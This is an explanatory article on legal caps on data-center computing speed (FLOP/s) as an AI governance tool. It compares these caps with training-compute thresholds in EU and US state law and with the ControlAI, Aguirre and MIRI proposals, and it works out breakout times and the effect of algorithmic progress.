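# Limits on the computing capacity of individual data centers as a way to govern AI

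## Training totals, computing speed and the size of today's data centers

A capacity cap is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence (AI) that would legally limit how many arithmetic operations per second the machines at one data center can perform, whatever the operator uses them for. The AI laws of the European Union and three American states are based instead on the total number of operations a developer uses to train one model, over weeks or months and at whatever speed. A law that banned training above some total would impose a per-run cap. These laws only set a regulated threshold, and a developer who crosses it may continue after taking on duties such as reporting and testing.

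### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A total in FLOP measures how much computation a task took, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine computes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. A slow car can cover any distance given enough time, so arguments about capacity caps have to account for how long a computation runs.

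AI chips are processors built for AI work. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the term only for high-end data-center hardware, which excludes the chips in phones and laptops. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task. Developers usually keep a whole cluster in one large data center, because exchanging data over long distances wastes computing time.

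In practice, a chip runs well below its peak speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that a workload achieves. The total work done is peak speed times utilization times the number of seconds. For example, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion operations per second) and an assumed utilization of 40 percent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations each second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day.

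Peak speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, because chips process shorter numbers faster. The H100, an Nvidia GPU that the field uses as a standard for comparison, has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half that, 10^15, on 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their rated 8-bit speed by the H100's. The choice of precision can double or halve the FLOP/s figure for the same building, which makes a legal definition harder to draft.

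Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running enormous amounts of data through it. Most of the computation goes into a long first phase called pre-training, which is followed by shorter rounds such as fine-tuning on narrower data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* puts the cumulative computation for inference at up to several orders of magnitude above the training total. A training run occupies one large machine for a limited period, while each request to a finished model can go to a separate copy on separate hardware. A capacity cap would apply to sites that do either kind of work, unlike a threshold on training totals,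 which covers only training.

### Why regulators count computation

The case for counting computation starts with scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors on unseen material fall fairly smoothly as developers train with more computation, more data and larger models. Abilities improve less smoothly. When OpenAI was developing GPT-3, an early large language model, small versions scored near zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and doubt that anything sudden happens inside the model. Either way, the training total gives a rough forecast of capability, and a developer can calculate that total before training begins, when there is no finished model to test.

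Computation also has a practical advantage over the other ingredients of AI, according to Sastry and colleagues. Anyone who has a copy of some data, an algorithm or a trained model can make another, but chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them and an owner or a government can keep a particular user away from them. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips in one place, drawing a great deal of electricity. A handful of firms also dominate several key steps in the chip supply chain, including design and fabrication. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch AI's database of worldwide AI chip sales, published in January 2026, covered chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

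These properties belong to the hardware, so they support limiting a site's computing speed at least as well as they support counting training operations. The link between computation and danger is the weaker part of the case. Estimates cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggest that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training computation would. A model that stays just under a fixed threshold is therefore more capable each year. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that the correlation between pre-training computation and capability has weakened. Newer systems such as OpenAI's o1 gain much of their skill by computing for longer while they answer, and developers increasingly train models on data that other models generated. Erben, Negele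 and colleagues still regard the training total as the best measure available before a model is released, provided that regulators use it to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models and do not expect it to track a fixed level of ability.

### Thresholds on training runs in current law

President Biden's Executive Order 14,110 of October 2023 introduced the first such threshold, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The surviving thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in the American states.

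Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues explain that the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against intrusion. The Act allows the figure to be updated as technology changes. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it rolled back nothing that already applied, so the 10^25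 presumption still stands.

Most published estimates of a model's training total count only the final pre-training run. The EU's definition also includes all other computation meant to improve the model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. One model can therefore have two different totals, and if they fall on either side of the threshold, the counting method determines whether the duties apply.

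California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to KPMG, it requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state. Which developers it covers depends mainly on a training total of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue test, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version closely tracks California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is the first to require independent audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI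 Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws have nearly identical definitions, so all three in effect use the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

Congress may adopt the same threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover only developers who train models above 10^26 operations. It had not become law by the end of November, and Trahan was proposing changes that would let stronger state laws stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House has also tried to override the state laws through an executive order and a legislative framework, neither of which is a statute.

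### How large the largest sites are

All of these thresholds count the total operations in a training run. Judging a limit on speed requires knowing how fast real data centers are, which their owners seldom publish. Epoch AI estimates their speed from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. It usually works out how much electrical power a site can supply to its computers, then how much computing the owner's usual chips can do with that power. In a few cases, including the sites of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the owner has disclosed the chips.

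In September 2024 the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, held the record with about 300,000. By late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus held it with about 760,000. Epoch AI fitted a trend to ten such records and found that the largest site's capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

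In Epoch AI's latest entry, from late 2026, the largest data center is Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second site in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* had estimated 1,112,000, at a capital cost of $35.8 billion. The newest figure is close to the trend of doubling every seven months, which would take capacity from 100,000 in September 2024 to about 1.4 million by November 2026. With more capacity under construction, Epoch AI projects 1.8 million for Colossus 2 early in 2027, and around 3.5 million or more for each of two other American sites by the start of 2028. Sites in China are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates about 81,000 for Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia.

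The growth trend is less certain than the capacity estimates for individual sites. Epoch AI expects the true capacity of a record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate about 80 percent of the time. When it randomly varied the data to simulate such errors, annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold (doubling every ten months) to 5.1-fold (doubling every five months). Even at the slower rate, a capacity cap set well above every existing site when a parliament began debating it could be below the largest sites by the time of the vote.

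Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have a common owner or operator and stand near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, even if no network connects them. A site may also serve several customers at once. The largest data center is therefore not necessarily the largest cluster. A cluster can also span several campuses, though this is uncommon and developers have shown it only below the scale of the biggest training runs.

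Proposed capacity caps are in FLOP/s, while Epoch AI's public estimates are in H100-equivalents. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so multiplying the number of H100-equivalents by 10^15 gives the approximate FLOP/s at that precision.

| Peak speed (FLOP/s, 16-bit) | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2's capacity, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | about 100 | 0.007% |
| 10^18 | about 1,000 | 0.07% |
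| 10^19 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 10^20 | about 100,000 | 7% |

Colossus 2 has a computing speed of roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s on this scale. It uses about 0.85 kilowatts of electricity for computing per H100-equivalent. With equally efficient chips, a site at 10^20 FLOP/s would need about 85 megawatts, and one at 10^17 FLOP/s would need about 85 kilowatts.

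## Who has proposed limits on data center capacity, and at what level

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four deal with methods of verification and set no thresholds. The other four would all ban training runs above some total amount of computation, but only two of them also set a hard limit on computing speed. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI, proposed a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*, equal to about 10,000 H100s. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Colossus 2, the largest existing data center, runs at about 150 times ControlAI's limit and 15 times Aguirre's.

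The higher of these figures, Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s, applies to the computation behind an AI system's outputs rather than to a data center's capacity, so a building could lawfully exceed it in some circumstances. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that forbids anyone to run a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The agreement sets no maximum size for a data center.

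### Treaties that limit only training runs

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, and Akash Wasil, a policy researcher, published a draft treaty whose main provision was a worldwide cap on the total computation used in a single AI training run. Countries that signed could have let companies build data centers of any size, as long as nobody used one for a training run above the cap.

Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues took the same approach in their 2025 plan for a "Pause Button". They would prohibit training above 10^25 FLOP, which the EU's AI Act regulates but allows. They argue that existing rules mostly govern how people use and deploy AI and leave the infrastructure for dangerous training runs largely unregulated.

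Although the ban applies to the total computation used in training, Al Ramiah and colleagues would enforce it mainly through hardware. The measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list for the plan include slower links between chips, firmware that stops working when its license expires, on-site inspectors, export controls and a cap on chip production. A production cap limits the world's stock of chips, but not how many one owner may put in one place. The plan has no FLOP/s threshold.

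*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and ends with its own, which also uses a compute threshold. Developing models above the threshold would carry additional requirements, but the proposal does not cap the capacity of individual data centers.

### ControlAI's hard limit and its license

*A Narrow Path*, whose first author is Miotti, adds a limit on speed to the limit on training. The plan is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, for at least 20 years. It begins with laws that individual countries could pass immediately, followed by international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. Researchers would work toward very powerful AI under human control only in the last phase.

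Koopmanschap and Barten give four thresholds for the plan, taken from its April 2025 edition. Training above 10^27 FLOP would be illegal, and training above 10^25 FLOP would need a license. Computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s would also be illegal, and speeds above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a license. An operator with fewer than about 100 H100s would therefore need no license, one with about 100 to 10,000 would need a license, and anything larger would be illegal.

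The plan's table classes 10^19 FLOP/s as a "strict" threshold, above which the activity is prohibited, but doesn't specify whether it applies to a building, a cluster or everything one company owns. If the limit applies to each building, a company could lawfully own a hundred data centers just under it, with about a million H100-equivalents in total, whereas a company-wide limit would let it fill only one of them. The table doesn't explain why 10^19 was chosen over a neighboring figure, so the only rationale given here is the plan's general aim of preventing superintelligence.

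Whichever reading is right, leading companies now operate far above the limit. Colossus 1 was already at ten times the limit in September 2024, and Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia is at about eight times. A government that adopted the limit for single sites would have to make owners shut down or split up existing facilities, as well as block new ones that exceed it.

For enforcement, Koopmanschap and Barten list a chip registry, inspectors, satellite and aerial surveillance, monitoring of electricity use, official approval before training, and switches that shut chips down. Cloud companies would also have to verify their customers' identities. Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralized than his own scheme because it would channel all frontier development through one international body. He endorses that plan but expects it to need more political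 will and coordination than his.

ControlAI's policy brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, keeps the licensing thresholds but omits both hard limits. Cloud providers and data centers "operating above 10^17 FLOP/s" would need a compute license, and developers would need a training license above 10^25 FLOP. A third license would cover applications that developers build on a licensed model, with automatic approval for applications that do not significantly increase the model's capabilities. An American edition of the brief has the same 10^17 FLOP/s threshold.

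The stated purpose of the compute license is to prevent the misuse of large-scale computing power for unregulated AI development. License holders would have to track their hardware and identify their customers, but the license would not limit the size of their data centers. These requirements would support the training license, because a regulator that knows who is renting large clusters is more likely to notice an unlicensed training run.

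ControlAI wants countries to turn their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced AI, into independent regulators with the power to issue these licenses. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a model or application to be shut down. Some bans would apply at any level of computation, including those on superintelligence and on AI systems that improve other AI systems. A developer who broke them could lose its licenses, have its systems deleted and face criminal prosecution.

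The threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would cover many organizations that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a small university cluster with a power capacity of about half a megawatt. A cluster of that size with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would have almost 600 H100-equivalents, nearly six times the licensing threshold. The wording also leaves unclear whether a cloud company's data centers are counted together or separately. A provider with twenty sites of 10^16 FLOP/s each is above the threshold as a company, though each site is below it. Counting the whole company would better serve ControlAI's purpose, since a customer could rent from several sites, but the threshold would then no longer apply to single data centers.

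Construction can also continue under a license requirement. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour set out ControlAI's opposition to a ban on new American data centers.

### Aguirre's limit on the speed of AI systems

Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He argues that governments should prevent the creation of autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, and he proposes that every jurisdiction hosting AI systems impose two hard limits. The first caps the total computation that goes into any output of an AI model at 10^27 FLOP, and the second caps the rate of computation behind a model's outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. He intends the limits to prevent AI "both from being too powerful and operating too quickly", and he expects superintelligent systems to be able to work hundreds of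 times faster than people.

The rate limit depends on definitions in the essay's *Appendixes*. Aguirre starts from what he calls the compute causal graph of an output, which includes every computation whose result could have changed that output. For a chatbot's answer, the graph includes the arithmetic that produced the answer, the training of the model and the preparation of its data. If another model generated some of the data, that model's training counts as well. The graph ends where a person has significantly changed the input. The Output Compute is the sum of these operations.

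The Inference Compute Rate is the speed at which this sum grows from one output to the next. If C₁ and C₂ are the Output Compute of two successive outputs, and t is the number of seconds between them, then

rate = (C₂ − C₁) / t

C₁ and C₂ both include the computation used to train the model, so it cancels out and only the new computation remains. For example, a system that performs 10^20 operations in two seconds to produce its next output has a rate of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half the proposed limit, however much computation went into its training.

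For a single neural network that produces outputs steadily, Aguirre puts this rate at approximately the total speed of the cluster that runs it. If a data center contains only one such cluster, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the AI system is in effect a limit on the data center. The two limits still differ somewhat, because the definition counts operations performed, while a capacity cap counts operations the hardware could perform. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster would need a peak of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s to do 10^20 useful operations a second.

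In other cases the two rules give different results. A supercomputer above 10^20 FLOP/s that only simulates the weather would violate a capacity cap of 10^20 but not Aguirre's limit, because it runs no AI system. A data center at 10^21 FLOP/s would comply with his limit if it ran fifty unconnected AI systems at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s each. Two buildings that each devote 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s to one connected system would together break his limit, though each would satisfy a capacity cap of 10^20. Aguirre's example implementation applies a limit of 10^27 FLOP to training and 10^20 FLOP/s to inference, so a company could train on a cluster of any speed as long as it stayed within the training total.

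The definition is hardest to apply to the most common case, a popular chatbot that runs as many identical copies, each serving different users. If a regulator treats all the answers as one series, the rate is the combined speed of all the copies, and a service using all of Colossus 2 could be far above the limit. If each conversation is its own series, the rate is a tiny fraction of that, and the service easily complies. Aguirre writes of limiting an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software", which suggests that copies should count together only if they exchange information. A law would have to settle this, because it determines whether the largest AI services are legal.

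Aguirre does propose a regulatory threshold based on hardware capacity, at a level a hundred times lower. In his example implementation, chips in a cluster with high-speed connections capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need stricter verification. A remote "governor" would have to regularly give them permission to keep running, and would receive data on their use and requests for more computation. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips.

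The main text applies the same number to models. Developers would have to report the computation used to train and operate any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth about $5 million. A tenfold gain from one generation of chips to the next is hard to explain unless he measures the B200's speed at a lower numerical precision than the H100's.

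Aguirre's hardware controls could also turn the limit on AI systems into something close to a capacity cap. One control is a list, built into each chip, of the other chips it may communicate with. These lists would limit the size of a connected cluster, and Aguirre suggests using them to keep a model below a set speed. A government that enforced the rate limit this way would limit how many chips can work together, whatever they were computing.

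Enforcement would begin in the United States. The executive branch would ask companies to stop new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and within about a year it would require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hardware operators would report to that agency and to their own governments. With its members' agreement, the agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

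Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it exceeded the training total of any model that existed when he wrote, and he accepts that better evidence might justify a different figure. He does not claim that either limit marks a known boundary of danger. He bases both limits on computation because inspectors can measure and verify it, though it is a very imperfect proxy for capability. The rate limit of 10^20 FLOP/s was about the capacity of the largest known data center six months before the essay appeared in March 2025. It also matches the speed at which President Biden's revoked order had required owners to report a cluster.

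He also concedes that limits at this level would probably not stop AI capable of serious social disruption. They are meant to prevent superintelligence, and he relies on liability law and safety regulation for less extreme systems. Developers whose models stayed at least ten times below both limits (no more than 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s) could escape the strictest form of liability.

### MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips

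MIRI's 2025 draft agreement has the lowest thresholds of any of these proposals. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of the totals in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP and require monitoring of training above 10^22 FLOP.

The hardware threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Owners would have to declare any larger cluster and keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one would require owners to gather their chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access, supported by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If the parties could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would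 have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

This arrangement limits how much computing power anyone can use without supervision, but it doesn't limit the size of a supervised data center. Colossus 2 could keep all of its chips and continue running permitted models if inspectors could verify the work, while a private owner with 20 H100s in an undeclared basement would be in violation. A capacity cap of 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s per site would instead put Colossus 2 in violation and allow the private owner's chips.

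The two parts of the agreement depend on each other. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is enforceable only if nobody can assemble enough chips in secret, and a cluster just under the hardware threshold would need about two years at full speed to reach that total. MIRI wants to postpone superintelligence until researchers have developed adequate safeguards, which it thinks could take decades, so the rules must keep working against a patient violator for a long time.

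The choice of 10^24 FLOP is nevertheless a judgment under uncertainty. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI explains that scaling laws cannot be used to determine the right number. These laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving quickly. They also predict a measure of performance that may not correspond to the dangerous abilities a treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI accepts that adopting its thresholds would mean gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement began. MIRI would leave the final figure to negotiators.

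The same reasoning counts against treating any of the higher limits as safe. Aguirre set his training limit just above the frontier of early 2025, so it would have allowed every model that existed then. MIRI set its limit well below the frontier so that some progress in algorithms would not immediately make it useless. The two limits differ by a factor of a thousand because Aguirre and MIRI disagree about how much risk and lost development to accept, and no measurement currently available would settle that disagreement.

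### Plans to slow AI down

Since the middle of 2026, prominent proposals have focused on the pace of AI development. The best known is Plan A, an essay by the AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* was widely read in Washington. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. They want the transition to superintelligence to take many years, perhaps a decade or more, and think it could take only one year on the present course. Kokotajlo argues that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. The timetable he and Larsen describe does not by itself amount to a capacity cap, because a government could pursue it with limits on single sites, on training runs or on research.

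The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes conditional "pacing" of automated AI research, meaning AI research done by AI systems. Policymakers would identify which activities pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, incentives would steer their chips and staff toward other work, such as safety research or running existing models for customers (inference). The proposal would restrict what data centers do without limiting their capacity. It would encourage large-scale inference, which a capacity cap would restrict along with training.

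*AI breakout time*, an essay on how to enforce a pause, rejects limits based on either the number of GPUs per owner or the amount of computation per training run. It proposes defining the limit by time instead, so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least a set period to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. A FLOP/s figure could be calculated from such a rule, but it would change as methods improved.

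### The thresholds compared

The table below lists the five proposals from 2025 or later with specific numbers, counting ControlAI's brief separately from *A Narrow Path*. It omits Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, which, like Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan, has only a per-run cap.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Speed regulated above (FLOP/s) | What the speed threshold applies to |
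|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none | not applicable |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | none | 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100-equivalents) | clusters, which must be in monitored facilities |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 | 10^17 | not specified by Koopmanschap and Barten |
| ControlAI's brief | none | none | 10^25 | 10^17 | cloud providers and data centers |
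| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 | 10^18 | ban: outputs of AI systems; regulation: models and connected clusters |

The figures for the four international proposals match those that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, but two of their labels for Aguirre's proposal need correcting. They list his 10^20 FLOP/s with the 10^19 FLOP/s of *A Narrow Path* as a strict limit on processing speed, although his definition concerns AI systems and their outputs. They also describe his lower thresholds as a licensing regime. This is accurate for clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s, which would need repeated permission to operate, but for training above 10^25 FLOP, Aguirre asks only that developers register the run and report the computation they used.

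## How a limit on speed bounds a training run

Simple arithmetic connects the speed limits in these proposals to their bans on large training runs. For a single run,

C = P × U × T

C is the total training computation in FLOP, P is the peak speed of the hardware in FLOP/s, U is utilization as a fraction between 0 and 1, and T is the length of the run in seconds. If the law fixes P, a developer can reach a larger C only by using the chips more efficiently or running them for longer, and U can never exceed 1. Solving for time gives

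T = C / (P × U)

If C is the size of a prohibited run, T is the breakout time, meaning the time a site of that capacity would need to complete it. A regulator who has a breakout time in mind can solve for speed instead, which gives the capacity cap that guarantees it:

P = C / (U × T)

MIRI's draft agreement relies on the same relation. Its limit on unmonitored operations per second would make an illegally large training run "infeasibly slow" (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

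### Worked examples

At 40 percent utilization, a site with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s does 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. It needs about 290 days to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size above which both ControlAI and Aguirre would ban training. A site with a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s needs about 8 years for the same run. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that MIRI would leave unmonitored, needs about 5 years to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but about 18 days to reach the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins.

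The table shows how long it takes to reach four totals of training compute, all at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision. The last row assumes that all of Colossus 2 is used for one run.

| Site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
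| 10^19 FLOP/s | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 20 days |

A cap on computing speed that constrains training runs of one size does little to constrain smaller runs. For example, a site at ControlAI's hard limit of 10^19 FLOP/s could finish a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

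Dividing a training threshold by a speed threshold gives the time a data center running at the speed threshold would take, at full utilization, to reach the training threshold. Each proposal has the same ratio for its bans as for its lower thresholds. In *A Narrow Path*, the ratio is 10^8 seconds for both the two bans and the two licensing thresholds, which becomes 8 years at 40 percent utilization. Aguirre's ratio is 10^7 seconds, or 290 days at the same utilization. His speed limit does not apply to training, so the 290 days describe a run under a capacity cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, not under the rule he proposed.

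Utilization affects these durations moderately. The 290 days become 386 at 30 percent utilization and 231 at 50 percent, and even perfect utilization would leave 116. Lower precision can matter more. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves every duration in the table if the law counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, as MIRI's draft does. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilization, which they consider optimistic but realistic, and find that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in 2 years.

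A cap guarantees a breakout time only if the regulator assumes conditions that favor the violator. Suppose a government wants a run of 10^27 FLOP to take at least a year. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, the formula gives a cap of 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 79,000 H100-equivalents. A violator who trains with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization would finish in under five months on the same hardware. To make that run take a full year, the government would have to set the cap at about 32,000 H100-equivalents.

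### Time to notice and respond

Breakout time is the time inspectors and governments have to discover a prohibited run, agree on what to do and stop it. In MIRI's draft, for example, each country would update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days. Inspectors would see more than thirty updates during an eight-year run and about three during a 290-day run. Colossus 2 could start and finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 20 days, between one update and the next. Inspectors would have other sources of information, but only those 20 days to use them.

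A long breakout time also makes the violation less attractive. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. Developers are already approaching that length, because training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would stretch a 10^27 FLOP run to just past nine months, which would inconvenience a commercial developer without clearly deterring one. A cap of 10^19 would make the run commercially pointless, though a government seeking a military advantage might still accept the wait.

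The formula gives the time a violator would need to train a model from scratch at one site. Linking several sites or starting from an existing model would shorten it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and nobody can recall those copies. MIRI's draft therefore sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent utilization would reach that limit in about six months, compared with five years to reach the main limit for a new model.

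MIRI's proposal leaves AI chips in existence so that people can go on using existing AI models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might let a country that abandoned the agreement move quickly. The breakout time could be much longer if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, because rebuilding might take a decade or more. The proposal relies on monitoring and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

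### How fast algorithms improve

The examples so far treat C as fixed, but every year better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. The breakout time for that capability therefore shrinks even if nobody adds chips.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. The standard figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023, in which Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold.

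MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests faster progress, based on models released from 2023 to 2025 and including the training that follows pre-training. For each level of capability, the author identified the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them, then fitted a line to measure how quickly the requirement fell. The median of these lines gives a sixteenfold improvement a year, while an average that weights the capability levels by the author's judgment gives sixtyfold. The author expects about a twentyfold improvement over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold. Some readers thought the method overstates progress, because developers may increasingly tune their models to the tests that define capability.

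*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures how much capability rose each year at a fixed training budget. The results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points on the paper's scale, with a median of about 0.4. Because the range is so wide, any single rate would be a weak basis for law.

### How a fixed cap loses force

If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor g each year, then after n years the breakout time for that capability is

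T = C / (P × U × gⁿ)

The next table applies this to a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today, again at 40 percent utilization. It assumes the compute required falls either threefold a year, the standard estimate, or sixfold a year, the top of the Safety Report's range.

| Years from now | Cap of 10^20, threefold | Cap of 10^20, sixfold | Cap of 10^19, threefold | Cap of 10^19, sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
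| 0 | 290 days | 290 days | 8 years | 8 years |
| 1 | 96 days | 48 days | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 32 days | 8 days | 320 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 11 days | 32 hours | 107 days | 13 days |
| 5 | 29 hours | 54 minutes | 12 days | 9 hours |

At the rate MIRI's researcher expects, twentyfold a year, the 8 years would shrink to 145 days after one year and to a week after two.

A violator could finish the run in less than 8 years by waiting for better algorithms before starting. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer confined to 10^19 FLOP/s could wait two years, by which time the run would take 320 days, and finish less than three years from now. If they improve sixfold a year, the developer could wait 18 months and finish about two years from now. The earliest finish comes from starting once the run would take 1/ln(g) years, where g is the yearly improvement factor. For threefold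 progress, that is about 11 months. This assumes that researchers elsewhere keep improving algorithms and that the violator can use their results.

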